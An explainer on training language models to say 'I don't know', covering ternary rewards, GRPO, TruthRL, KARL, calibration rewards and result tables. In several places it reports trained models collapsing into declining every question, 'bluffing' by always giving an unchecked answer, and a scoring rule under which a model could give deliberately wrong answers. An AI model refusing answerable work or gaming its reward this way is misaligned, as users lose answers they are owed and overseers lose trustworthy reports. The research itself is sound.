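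Xu and colleagues report a similar advantage for RLKF. With a cautious system prompt, Llama 2 7B Chat solved 10.4% of GSM8K problems. Supervised refusal training on arithmetic reduced this to 4.7%, while RLKF raised it to 17.0%. This was not an even comparison, because RLKF's training included GSM8K questions, though not their answers, and the supervised training did not. Removing the cautious prompt instead of training the model raised the share solved to 24.6%, but also produced many more errors. In Wei and colleagues' tests of Qwen answering from memory, RLKF fell between the untrained model and R-Tuning, with 39.1% wrong answers and 16.5% correct ones.

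*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses CRaFT for the knowledge-based part of refusal training in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study finds that declining for lack of knowledge and declining on safety grounds involve similar changes in a model's internal activations, with cosine similarity peaking at about 0.7 to 0.8. Training on "I don't know" examples may therefore partly teach a model a general tendency to refuse.

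The order of training also mattered. Safety training followed by knowledge-refusal training substantially reduced the models' general ability and how often they answered factual questions correctly. The reverse order largely preserved both. A developer who adds refusal examples to a model that has already had safety training should therefore check for these losses.

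## What changes when declining earns more than a wrong answer?

A ternary reward avoids outdated "I don't know" labels because it needs no labels made in advance. Instead, the developer has to choose three reward values, and the gaps between them determine how sure the model should be before it answers.

### The break-even confidence

Call the rewards for a right answer, for declining and for a wrong answer R, D and W. A model whose answer has probability p of being right earns pR + (1 − p)W on average by answering, and D by declining. Answering earns more when

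p > (D − W) / (R − W)

The fraction on the right is the break-even confidence. It stays the same if the developer adds the same amount to all three rewards or doubles them all.

| Reward for right / declining / wrong | Break-even confidence | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| +1 / 0 / 0 | 0% | Ordinary right-or-wrong training |
| +1 / 0 / −1 | 50% | TruthRL |
| +2 / 0 / −3 | 60% | Kang and colleagues' experiments with PPO |
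| +1 / 0 / −3 | 75% | Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.75 |

Under the +1/0/−1 reward, a random date for Kalai's birthday earns about −0.99 on average, so declining is better by almost a full point.

Kalai and colleagues set the penalty for an error from t, the confidence above which they want the model to answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so an answer with a 75% chance of being right earns 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 on average, the same as declining. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives this penalty as 2.) An equivalent scheme gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for declining and 0 for an error.

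The idea of scoring a wrong answer below a declined one is much older than language models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* cites a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejected inputs in recognition systems. India's engineering entrance exam also subtracts points for wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT.

Kalai and colleagues propose the rule for tests, with the threshold stated in each question. The right threshold depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. One model can do best at every threshold if the threshold is given in the prompt; otherwise the developer must choose a single trade-off between wrong answers and unanswered questions.

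Models already respond somewhat to a stated scoring rule. On SimpleQA, researchers offered half credit for declining, equivalent to a penalty of one point per error. GPT-5's score with that penalty rose from 0.05 without the offer to 0.18 with it, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Both still guessed too much at higher penalties, so developers may also need to use the rule as a training reward.

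### One group of four answers

TruthRL, the method that Wei and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trains with the +1/0/−1 reward. It uses GRPO, where an answer's score relative to its group is its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a question four times, once correctly, once with "I don't know" and twice wrongly. The table compares the ternary reward with the binary reward in Wei and colleagues' experiments. The binary reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

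| Answer | Binary reward | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong (each of two) | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

Under the binary reward, the average reward is −0.5, and the abstention and the errors have the same negative advantage. Under the ternary reward, the average is −0.25 and the abstention scores above it, so training reinforces "I don't know", though much less than the correct answer.

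Declining becomes less likely only when the group's average is above zero, which happens when correct answers outnumber errors. With two correct answers, one abstention and one error, the average is +0.25 and the abstention's advantage is −0.30. Each group therefore works like a small poll of the model's chance of being right. For any three rewards, GRPO reinforces declining if

correct answers / (correct answers + errors) < (D − W) / (R − W)

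The right-hand side is again the break-even confidence. The share of correct answers in the group takes the place of p, so there is no need to prompt the model for its confidence.

A model that is right 60% of the time should answer, but a single small group can push it toward declining. In groups with three attempts and one abstention, errors outnumber correct answers about 35% of the time. Averaged over many groups, training still discourages declining.

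For a question like Kalai's birthday, most groups contain no correct answer. The binary reward then gives every reply −1, and training changes nothing. With one abstention and three wrong dates, the ternary reward gives the abstention an advantage of +1.73, the same as the correct answer gets in the binary column above. If all four replies are wrong dates, neither reward changes the model, so it can learn to decline more often only if it already declines some of the time. Wei and colleagues prompt the model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain, and before training Llama did so on about 8% of CRAG questions with retrieved documents.

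The researchers call a group "anti-abstention" if it contains an abstention and at least one correct answer, and report that the share of abstentions in such groups fell during training. The label is too broad because it would include the group in the table, where the abstention gains. The share probably fell because of groups in which most responses were correct.

### Training on one set of questions, testing on four

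As in their tests of R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG. They tested the models on CRAG, on NaturalQuestions, where most questions need a single fact, and on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where questions require combining several. The models answered from memory in one setting and with retrieved text in the other, receiving up to 50 web pages for each CRAG question and Wikipedia passages for the rest. They reasoned step by step before answering, and a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, compared their answers with reference answers.

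The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, so it probably did little to stop the models from declining more often. The table shows averages over the four sets.

| Model and setting | Before training (correct / wrong) | Binary reward (correct / wrong) | Ternary reward (correct / wrong) | Declined after ternary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, from memory | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% | 48.5% |
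| Qwen, from memory | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama, with retrieval | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen, with retrieval | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% | 47.8% |

The binary reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated refusals. The ternary reward cut errors by more than half in every setting. On CRAG with retrieval, for example, it reduced Llama's wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without retrieval, R-Tuning gave Qwen an error rate similar to the ternary reward's but only about half as many correct answers.

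The loss of accuracy under the ternary reward looks small when measured against the untrained model but larger when measured against binary training. With retrieval, Llama averaged 44.4% correct under the ternary reward and 52.2% under the binary one. The ternary reward lowered accuracy by 7.8 points but also lowered errors by 28.9 points, or 3.7 fewer errors for each correct answer lost.

These figures also show roughly what the model gave up by declining. Of all questions, the binary-trained Llama attempted an additional 36.7% and answered an additional 7.8% correctly. If the two models otherwise knew the same things, about 21% of the withheld answers would have been right. This is well below the break-even confidence of 50%, so under this reward the model was mostly right to withhold them. In the other three settings, the share was between 12% and 22%.

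The threshold carried over less well to MuSiQue, the hardest set. A model that answered only when it had at least an even chance of being right would have at least as many correct answers as errors, but both models had more errors than correct answers in both settings. Under their training reward, they would have scored higher by declining every question. Llama answering from memory was the furthest off, with 8.2% correct and 16.0% wrong.

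### Hard questions and other checks

Wei and colleagues also tested difficult CRAG questions that almost none of the methods could answer. With retrieval, the TruthRL version of Llama declined 84.5% of them and got the other 15.5% wrong. The binary-trained model gave a wrong answer to nearly all of them. This is good evidence that TruthRL reduces guessing on questions the model can't answer. But the set can't measure over-refusal, because it contains hardly any questions that a model could have answered correctly.

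The results are more encouraging on CRAG questions that offer two candidates, such as which of two things is larger. These questions invite guessing. Before training, Llama got 49.5% right and 39.8% wrong, and declined 10.7%. After TruthRL, it got 68.9% right and 16.5% wrong, and declined 14.6%, so most of the improvement came from more correct answers. On GSM8K, which was not used in training, the model solved 84.6% of the problems, slightly more than before, and declined 2.7%.

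Training on fresh samples appears to be important. The researchers also trained Llama with DPO on pairs that ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer for questions it had always failed. One round lowered the rate of wrong answers from 54.1% to 51.1% on average. Rebuilding the pairs after each round lowered the rate to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. TruthRL reached 18.8%. A binary reward with an added reward for declining questions pre-labelled as unknown also helped less than TruthRL, leaving the rate at 38.3%.

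The checker had an even larger effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers during training with a simple rule-based program, Llama answered only 3.6% of CRAG questions, all incorrectly, and declined the rest. A rule-based checker probably rejects many correct answers because their wording differs from the answer key. The break-even formula applies to the chance that the checker will accept an answer, so an overly strict checker makes declining the better choice even when the model knows the answer.

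The method also worked on models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, though larger models had less room to improve. On CRAG, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's wrong answers fell from 27.1% to 18.2%, and its correct answers rose slightly. After training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct averaged fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 on the four sets (21.0% against 28.3%), but also fewer correct ones (50.9% against 65.1%).

### Is zero the right reward for declining?

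To test the choice of zero as the reward for declining, the researchers trained Llama with two other values and left the +1 and −1 rewards unchanged. The results are for CRAG with retrieval.

| Reward for declining | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

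The model declined more often as the reward for declining rose, as the formula predicts. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points. The next increase reduced errors by only 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1 points. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* reports the same kind of trade-off in its 2026 experiments with several models and datasets.

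The sizes of these changes give a rough test of the formula. If the three models differ only in when they decline, about 63% of the answers withheld in the second step would have been right, which is between the break-even confidences of 50% and 75%, as the formula predicts. In the first step, only about 13% would have been right, while the formula predicts between 25% and 50%. So the model trained with −0.5 was still answering many questions that it should have declined even under its own reward.

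Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for declining gives the best balance, but this depends on how they score answers. Their "truthfulness" score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with declining counted as zero, the same weights as in the training reward. On this score, the model trained with zero gets 37.2, against 34.7 for +0.5 and 30.8 for −0.5. If each wrong answer subtracted three points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%, the model trained with +0.5 would come first, at 3.1 against −1.6 for zero.

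The same issue affects the comparison with other methods, because most were not trained to maximise this score. As a check, the researchers changed the weight of declining in the score to −0.5 and then +0.5, without retraining any models. TruthRL still scored highest (25.2 and 49.2, respectively), followed by R-Tuning (5.9 and 24.5).

This check leaves out the binary-trained model, which is the strongest alternative when declining is heavily penalized. Based on the published percentages, it would score about 20.7 with declining weighted at −0.5, still below TruthRL. It would overtake TruthRL if the penalty for declining exceeded about 0.7 points, nearly the penalty for an error. When declining scores zero, TruthRL beats binary training for Llama with retrieval, averaged over the four sets, as long as an error subtracts more than about a quarter of what a correct answer adds. TruthRL therefore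 beats binary training for most uses in which errors matter at all.

### A less favourable test

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University found a much larger downside. They trained the same two models with the same +1/0/−1 reward on 19,200 examples from NaturalQuestions, without retrieval. The table shows results on new questions from that dataset.

| Model | Before training (correct / wrong) | Binary reward (correct / wrong) | Ternary reward (correct / wrong) | Declined after ternary training |
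|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.7% / 55.3% | 56.3% / 43.7% | 34.9% / 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.0% / 44.5% | 37.0% / 63.0% | 11.9% / 5.1% | 83.0% |

Compared with binary training, Llama lost 21.4 points of accuracy and Qwen lost 25.1. By the same reasoning as before, about 40% of the answers Llama withheld would have been right, and about 30% of Qwen's. On average, declining was still the better choice under this reward, but the models gave up far more correct answers than in Wei and colleagues' tests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, 58% of the answers Llama withheld would have been right. That is above the threshold, so Llama declined too often even under its own reward.

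Gao and colleagues blame groups that contain errors and abstentions but no correct answer. Early in training, these made up most of the groups that mixed abstentions with other replies. Training reinforces declining in every such group, as it does for the question about Kalai's birthday. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, this reinforcement is just as strong when the reward for declining is only slightly higher than the reward for an error. A model can therefore learn to decline in general before it learns to retrieve answers it has stored.

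Binary training raised Llama's accuracy on NaturalQuestions by 17.6 points, so the model was capable of more correct answers than it gave at first. Under the ternary reward, its accuracy ended up lower than before training. In the run with the smallest batches, it declined every question. All its replies then earned the same reward, so training had no further effect.

It isn't clear why Wei and colleagues saw so much less of this. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, a 2026 paper on such collapses, suggests that curated questions or retrieved documents may have protected TruthRL. Wei and colleagues also searched widely for good training settings, while Gao and colleagues ran the ternary reward as a baseline for their own method.

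Under that method, KARL, declining earns +1 if none of the group's sampled answers is correct and −1 if at least one is. An early stage of training also uses the binary reward for half of the data, to draw out what the model knows before it learns to decline. On NaturalQuestions, Llama trained this way got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong. It recovered some of the lost correct answers but made more errors than with the ternary reward.

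*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the reward for declining as training proceeds. It beat the fixed ternary reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

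## How much should declining be worth?

Under a ternary reward, "I don't know" always receives the same reward, while an answer is rewarded only if it is right. Early in training, the model is right less often than it will be later, so declining can earn more reward on average before the model has learned to answer. This may have happened in the KARL experiments, where one model ended up declining every question. The reward for declining affects how sure a trained model must be before it answers, but if it is too high, the model may also stop answering altogether.

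### A sure payment against an uncertain one

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a rule for when this happens. Suppose declining pays b, a correct answer pays r and a wrong answer pays nothing, and the model is right with probability p when it answers. If m of the n replies in a GRPO group decline, then on average

advantage of declining = (n − m)/n × (b − pr)

advantage of answering = m/n × (pr − b)

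In every group that contains both kinds of reply, which kind wins depends only on whether pr is larger than b. The rule predicts that the model keeps answering if pr/b is above 1 and gradually comes to decline every time if it is below 1.

This is the same break-even condition, but it uses the model's average success rate instead of its chance of being right on one question. The rule also applies to a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −λ for an error. Adding λ to all three values gives b = λ and r = 1 + λ, so the critical penalty is λ = p/(1 − p).

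Most of the paper is about bluffing, where the guaranteed reward goes to a reply other than "I don't know". In its code experiments, a model judges whether a program has a bug. It gets a reward of b for answering "correct", without any check, and r for answering "buggy" only if it also gives an input on which the program fails. A model that collapses calls every program correct. In the abstention experiments, the unchecked reply is "I don't know", so a model that collapses claims not to know things it does know.

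### Four penalties on grade-school maths

For the abstention experiments, Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. Before training, the model declined 2% of the test problems, and 70.1% of its answers to training problems were correct. The critical penalty was therefore 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties from one quarter to four times this value.

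| Penalty for an error | Break-even confidence | pr/b before training | Test problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1.90 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 1.07 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 0.94 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 0.78 | 99% or more (two runs) |

The third row doesn't fit the simple rule, since pr/b started below 1 but the model kept answering. This happened because p rose during training. Within 40 steps, the model's accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 75%, and from then on answering earned more reward than declining. Most of the rise probably came from better maths rather than from declining hard problems, because accuracy also rose from 71% to 79% in a run with the lowest penalty, where the model hardly ever declined.

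Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. Below the threshold, training makes answers rarer but more accurate, and the model recovers if its accuracy passes the break-even point while it still answers often enough. At the highest penalty, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, well short of the 90% needed to break even, and in both runs the model had stopped answering by step 80.

The two collapsed models declined even the problems that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. Answering those problems would almost certainly have earned a point, so a model that judged each problem separately would have kept answering them. At penalties below the critical value, the models still answered most problems on which their earlier success rate was below break-even. The model at the 2.9 penalty was somewhat selective, declining 11% of the problems it had solved at most five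 times out of eight and 1% of the rest. In these runs, the penalty affected how often the models declined much more than which problems they declined.

The evidence on abstention is thin because it comes from six runs of one small model, with only one run just below the threshold. But the rule also held in the code and logic experiments. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse.

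These experiments left out standard GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, a step that can move the threshold. Suppose seven of eight replies decline and one answers. After the division, the answer's advantage is +√7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. A penalty of 10 then works like a penalty of 1, and the break-even confidence shifts to 50%. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this result to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. Because of this effect, a developer who sets a harsh penalty in standard GRPO may not get the threshold given by the formula.

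### Dips, recoveries and a schedule

The logic experiments test more directly whether a model recovers because its accuracy grows. The model had to decide whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. Answering that it did earned a guaranteed reward, while answering that it did not earned a reward only if the justification passed a validity check. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate. The expected reward was the same at first, but it rose with better attempts only under the check. With pr/b at 0.95, all four runs with the check fell and then recovered, while all four with the lottery collapsed. The abstention experiments had no such control.

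A run can also fall at first when pr/b is above 1. In the code task, half of the programs have no bug, and training on them makes the verdict "correct" more likely for buggy programs too. With pr/b at 1.25, a 3-billion-parameter coding model went from recognising 66% of buggy programs to recognising none by step 30, then climbed back to 39% by step 100. When the researchers removed the bug-free programs from training, the dip disappeared.

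Every GSM8K problem has an answer, so this pull was absent from the abstention runs. Mixing unanswerable questions into the training data would introduce it, because "I don't know" is the right reply to those questions. The theory predicts that the model would then also decline many more answerable questions early in training, though this might pass with further training.

Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a high reward for correct answers relative to the guaranteed reward, then lowering it once the model's current success rate is high enough for pr/b to stay above 1. On the harder version of the logic task, three runs that went through a phase with the higher reward gave the honest verdict on at least 67% of the relevant test cases throughout. Three runs that trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and had recovered only to between 20% and 47%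 after 160 steps.

The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small penalty for errors and raise it as accuracy improves. Bottman and Oblomkov did not try this on the maths problems. KARL uses a right-or-wrong reward in its early stage for similar reasons.

### Changing the payment for declining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and varied the reward for declining. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, on about 8,000 examples. The table shows results on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as an extra option. The pr/b columns use each model's success rate before training, which was 48% for Granite and 71% for Qwen.

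| Reward for declining | Break-even confidence | Granite: pr/b | Granite: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen: pr/b | Qwen: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 1.92 | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 2.82 | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 1.28 | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 1.88 | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.96 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 1.41 | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0.74 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 1.09 | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41% |

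The results fit the rule from Bottman and Oblomkov well. Granite mostly stopped answering once pr/b fell below 1, while Qwen stayed above 1 and kept answering. A reward of zero for declining, which worked best in TruthRL, was therefore already too high for Granite. For Qwen, raising the reward from −0.5 to +0.3 cut errors by 29 percentage points and correct answers by 13. These percentages are rough because the test set had only about 100 questions.

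On competition maths problems, Granite had the opposite difficulty. It declined only 0.03% of them before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no refusals to reinforce. With a reward of −0.25 for declining, the trained model never declined, solving 66% of the problems and getting the rest wrong.

Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first fine-tuning the model on examples labelled "I don't know". In one version, they put that label on the problems the model had got wrong. After reinforcement learning, this version declined 26% of the problems when declining earned −0.6, 81% at −0.25 and 96% at zero. The jump between −0.6 and −0.25 is about where the rule would place it, since only about 27% of the model's answers at −0.6 were right. Labelling a random 30% of the examples worked better. At a reward of −0.5, that version got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and declined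 39%. Jha and colleagues think the first version did worse because, after fine-tuning, it was already replying "I don't know" about 60% of the time.

### Raising the penalty for errors

*Honesty over Accuracy* instead varies the penalty for a wrong answer, using a method called Reinforced Hesitation. It tests penalties up to 20, which corresponds to a break-even confidence of 95%. Jha and colleagues' highest reward on the medical questions is equivalent to a penalty of only 1.86.

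The first experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about an island where each inhabitant either always tells the truth or always lies. The model had to work out which of five to seven inhabitants were liars. With a penalty of 1, it declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it came to decline every puzzle and did not start answering again.

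*Honesty over Accuracy* interprets the recovery as the model learning where to decline. A race between declining and improving answers would produce the same pattern, and the length limit may have made that race harder. A reply that ran past 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) lost half the penalty for an error, and at the start this happened on about 25% of easy puzzles. Even if every other attempt had been right, an attempt would have earned on average

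0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × λ/2 = 0.75 − 0.125λ

This is below zero for any penalty above 6, so at penalties of 10 and 20 declining briefly was the better choice until the model learned to write shorter solutions. It learned to do so in time only at a penalty of 10.

A second set of experiments used a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, and difficult competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model first trained briefly on the answer format. The table shows results on 2,538 problems.

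| Penalty for an error | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 produced most of the useful change, cutting errors by 5.2 percentage points and correct answers by only 0.9. Raising it from 5 to 10 cut errors by another 2.5 points and correct answers by 19. About 88% of the answers withheld in that last step would have been right, which is, as expected, between the break-even confidences for those two penalties, 83% and 91%.

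Training with the same penalty used for scoring did not always give the best score. Based on the published percentages, the model trained with a penalty of 1 scores highest when each error subtracts two or five points. At five points per error, it scores 56.4, against 55.7 for the model trained with a penalty of 5. At ten points per error, the model trained with a penalty of 10 is clearly ahead. When errors are moderately harmful, a developer may therefore lose little by training with a small penalty, which also carries less risk of collapse.

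Asking again can recover some declined answers. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 1 solved 77.5% at the first attempt and declined 19.5%. When the researchers repeated each declined puzzle up to 64 times and kept the first answer, its total rose to 92.5% solved, with about 7% wrong. The model trained without a penalty solved about 84%. Repetition works for puzzles because a new attempt may find a solution. For a fact the model never stored, such as Kalai's birthday, repeating the question would only give it more chances to guess.

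A single model that adjusts to a penalty stated in the prompt would be more convenient than a separate model for each penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* tried to train one by picking a random penalty for each MATH problem and stating it. The model's rate of declining varied by only 8 points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. Training with the average penalty of 3.6 worked slightly better. A single model may therefore need a better training method before it can follow a threshold stated in each question, as Kalai and colleagues propose.

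### Adjusting the payment for each question

The group of answers that GRPO samples for each question gives a rough estimate of how hard the question is for the model. TIAR, Pan and colleagues' method, uses this estimate to adjust the reward for declining. If c of the sampled answers are correct and w are wrong, the estimated success rate is p̂ = c/(c + w), and the proposed reward for declining is 1 − 2p̂. This is +1 if every answer is wrong, 0 if half are correct and −1 if all are correct.

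Putting this value straight into the reward raises the group's average reward on a hard question, which reduces the advantage of a rare correct answer. In a test, this version lowered accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%. TIAR therefore calculates the advantages with the usual +1/0/−1 reward, then adds 1 − 2p̂ only to the advantage of declining.

In a group with one correct answer, one "I don't know" and two errors, the fixed reward gives the abstention an advantage of +0.30. Since p̂ is 1/3, TIAR adds 0.33, which roughly doubles it. In a group with two correct answers, one abstention and one error, TIAR moves the advantage from −0.30 to −0.63. The sign stays the same in both cases because the adjustment and the fixed reward both change direction at a success rate of 50%. TIAR therefore strengthens the push towards or away from declining without changing the threshold.

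Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B for 20 steps on 656 questions from CRAG, with groups of eight samples. They then tested the models on AbstentionBench, a collection of datasets about when to decline. The F1 score for declining combines how often a model declines when it should with how often its refusals are justified. On six representative datasets, Llama's score was within about two points of its score under the fixed reward, higher on four and lower on two.

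These differences may be noise, since each result comes from one training run. When the researchers varied the strength of the adjustment, accuracy on one dataset was 54% with no adjustment, 37% at a strength of 0.3, 56% at 0.5 and 55% at 1. A real effect would be unlikely to drop and recover like this. The training was also too short to show much about the risk of collapse. On a question the model always gets wrong, TIAR adds a full point to the advantage of declining, and KARL's developers attribute early over-refusal to groups of responses to such questions.

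### Rewarding an honest confidence instead

All of these designs fix a threshold during training. Another approach is to have the model give each answer with a probability that it is right, and let the user set the threshold. For this to work, the reward must be highest, on average, when the model reports the probability it actually estimates. Statisticians call a scoring formula with this property a proper scoring rule.

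Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the best-known example, the Brier score, in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. Then

reward = c − (q − c)²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p. The average rewards for an answer with a 30% chance of being right are as follows.

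| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 90% | −0.27 |

A model guessing Kalai's birthday at random should therefore state a confidence of about 0.3%. The user can then ignore answers below 50%, 75% or any other level they choose.

This reward is closely related to the ternary one. Consider the scheme that pays 1 for a correct answer, t for declining and 0 for an error, so that t is the break-even confidence. Suppose a model answers whenever its stated confidence q is above t. Averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, its reward is

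qc + (1 − q²)/2 = ½ + ½ × [c − (q − c)²]

The expression in square brackets is RLCR's reward. RLCR therefore trains the model as if every possible threshold came up equally often, whereas a ternary reward trains it for a single threshold.

RLCR also offers no guaranteed reward that can beat an honest attempt. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, while an honest attempt with probability p of being right earns p² on average. The expected reward is therefore still highest for the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove this and show that it fails for some other proper scoring rules. The logarithmic score, for example, penalises a report by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Under that score, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns about 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, which is less than the 0 earned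 by a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

*Rewarding Doubt*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses a version of the logarithmic score. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The score is capped so that a single error stated with full confidence doesn't receive an infinite penalty. According to Damani and colleagues, this method rewards only calibration and not correctness, so a capable model could learn to give wrong answers on purpose and state zero confidence in them. Although they developed a rival method, their criticism follows from the form of the reward.

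### How reliable are the stated numbers?

Damani and colleagues, whose paper also appeared at ICLR in 2026, trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two relevant paragraphs. They tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

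| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model that predicts confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the stated confidence much more accurate with almost no loss of correct answers. Most of this improvement came from the reward itself. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

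A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave 62% confidence to every HotpotQA answer would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help a user decide which answers to trust. When one correct answer was compared with one wrong answer, RLCR gave the correct one higher confidence 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A user who accepted only high-confidence answers would therefore still reject many correct ones.

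Stated confidence is also less reliable outside the training data. A calibration error of 0.21 means that it was off by 21 percentage points on average. The model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that could not all be true. So a threshold of 75% may let through many more errors than the user expects.

*Honesty over Accuracy* compares the two approaches on MATH by training a model in the style of RLCR and withholding its answers when its stated confidence is below the break-even level. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty. Reinforced Hesitation scored higher at every other penalty, especially the high ones. Its developers ran this comparison themselves, and they trained a separate model for each penalty, whereas the RLCR-style model states its confidence and so can serve users with different thresholds.

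## What happens to long answers when unsupported claims are penalised?

A single reward for declining to answer works for a question with one answer, but a biography of Kalai may mix facts the model knows with details it would have to invent. Researchers therefore reward long answers either for the share of claims that a checker can confirm or for containing no claim that fails the check.

### From an answer to a list of verdicts

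Most checkers, including FActScore, which Kang and colleagues used, split an answer into short claims and compare each one with retrieved text. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta, uses VeriScore, a later checker that extracts only claims a search could settle and looks for evidence through Google rather than only in Wikipedia. Given the sentence "Kalai, born on 15 June, is a brilliant computer scientist", VeriScore would check the date and the profession and ignore "brilliant".

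The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. The Meta researchers process all of an answer's sentences and claims at the same time, which takes less than five seconds with 32 graphics processors running the checker's language model. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* does not split answers into claims. A language model checks the whole answer for contradictions with the retrieved text, which makes training two to four times as fast as with VeriScore. This method gives a single verdict on the answer, without counting true and false claims.

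### When the search finds nothing

The retrieved text may support a claim, contradict it or not mention it. Rewards differ most in how they treat claims the text doesn't mention.

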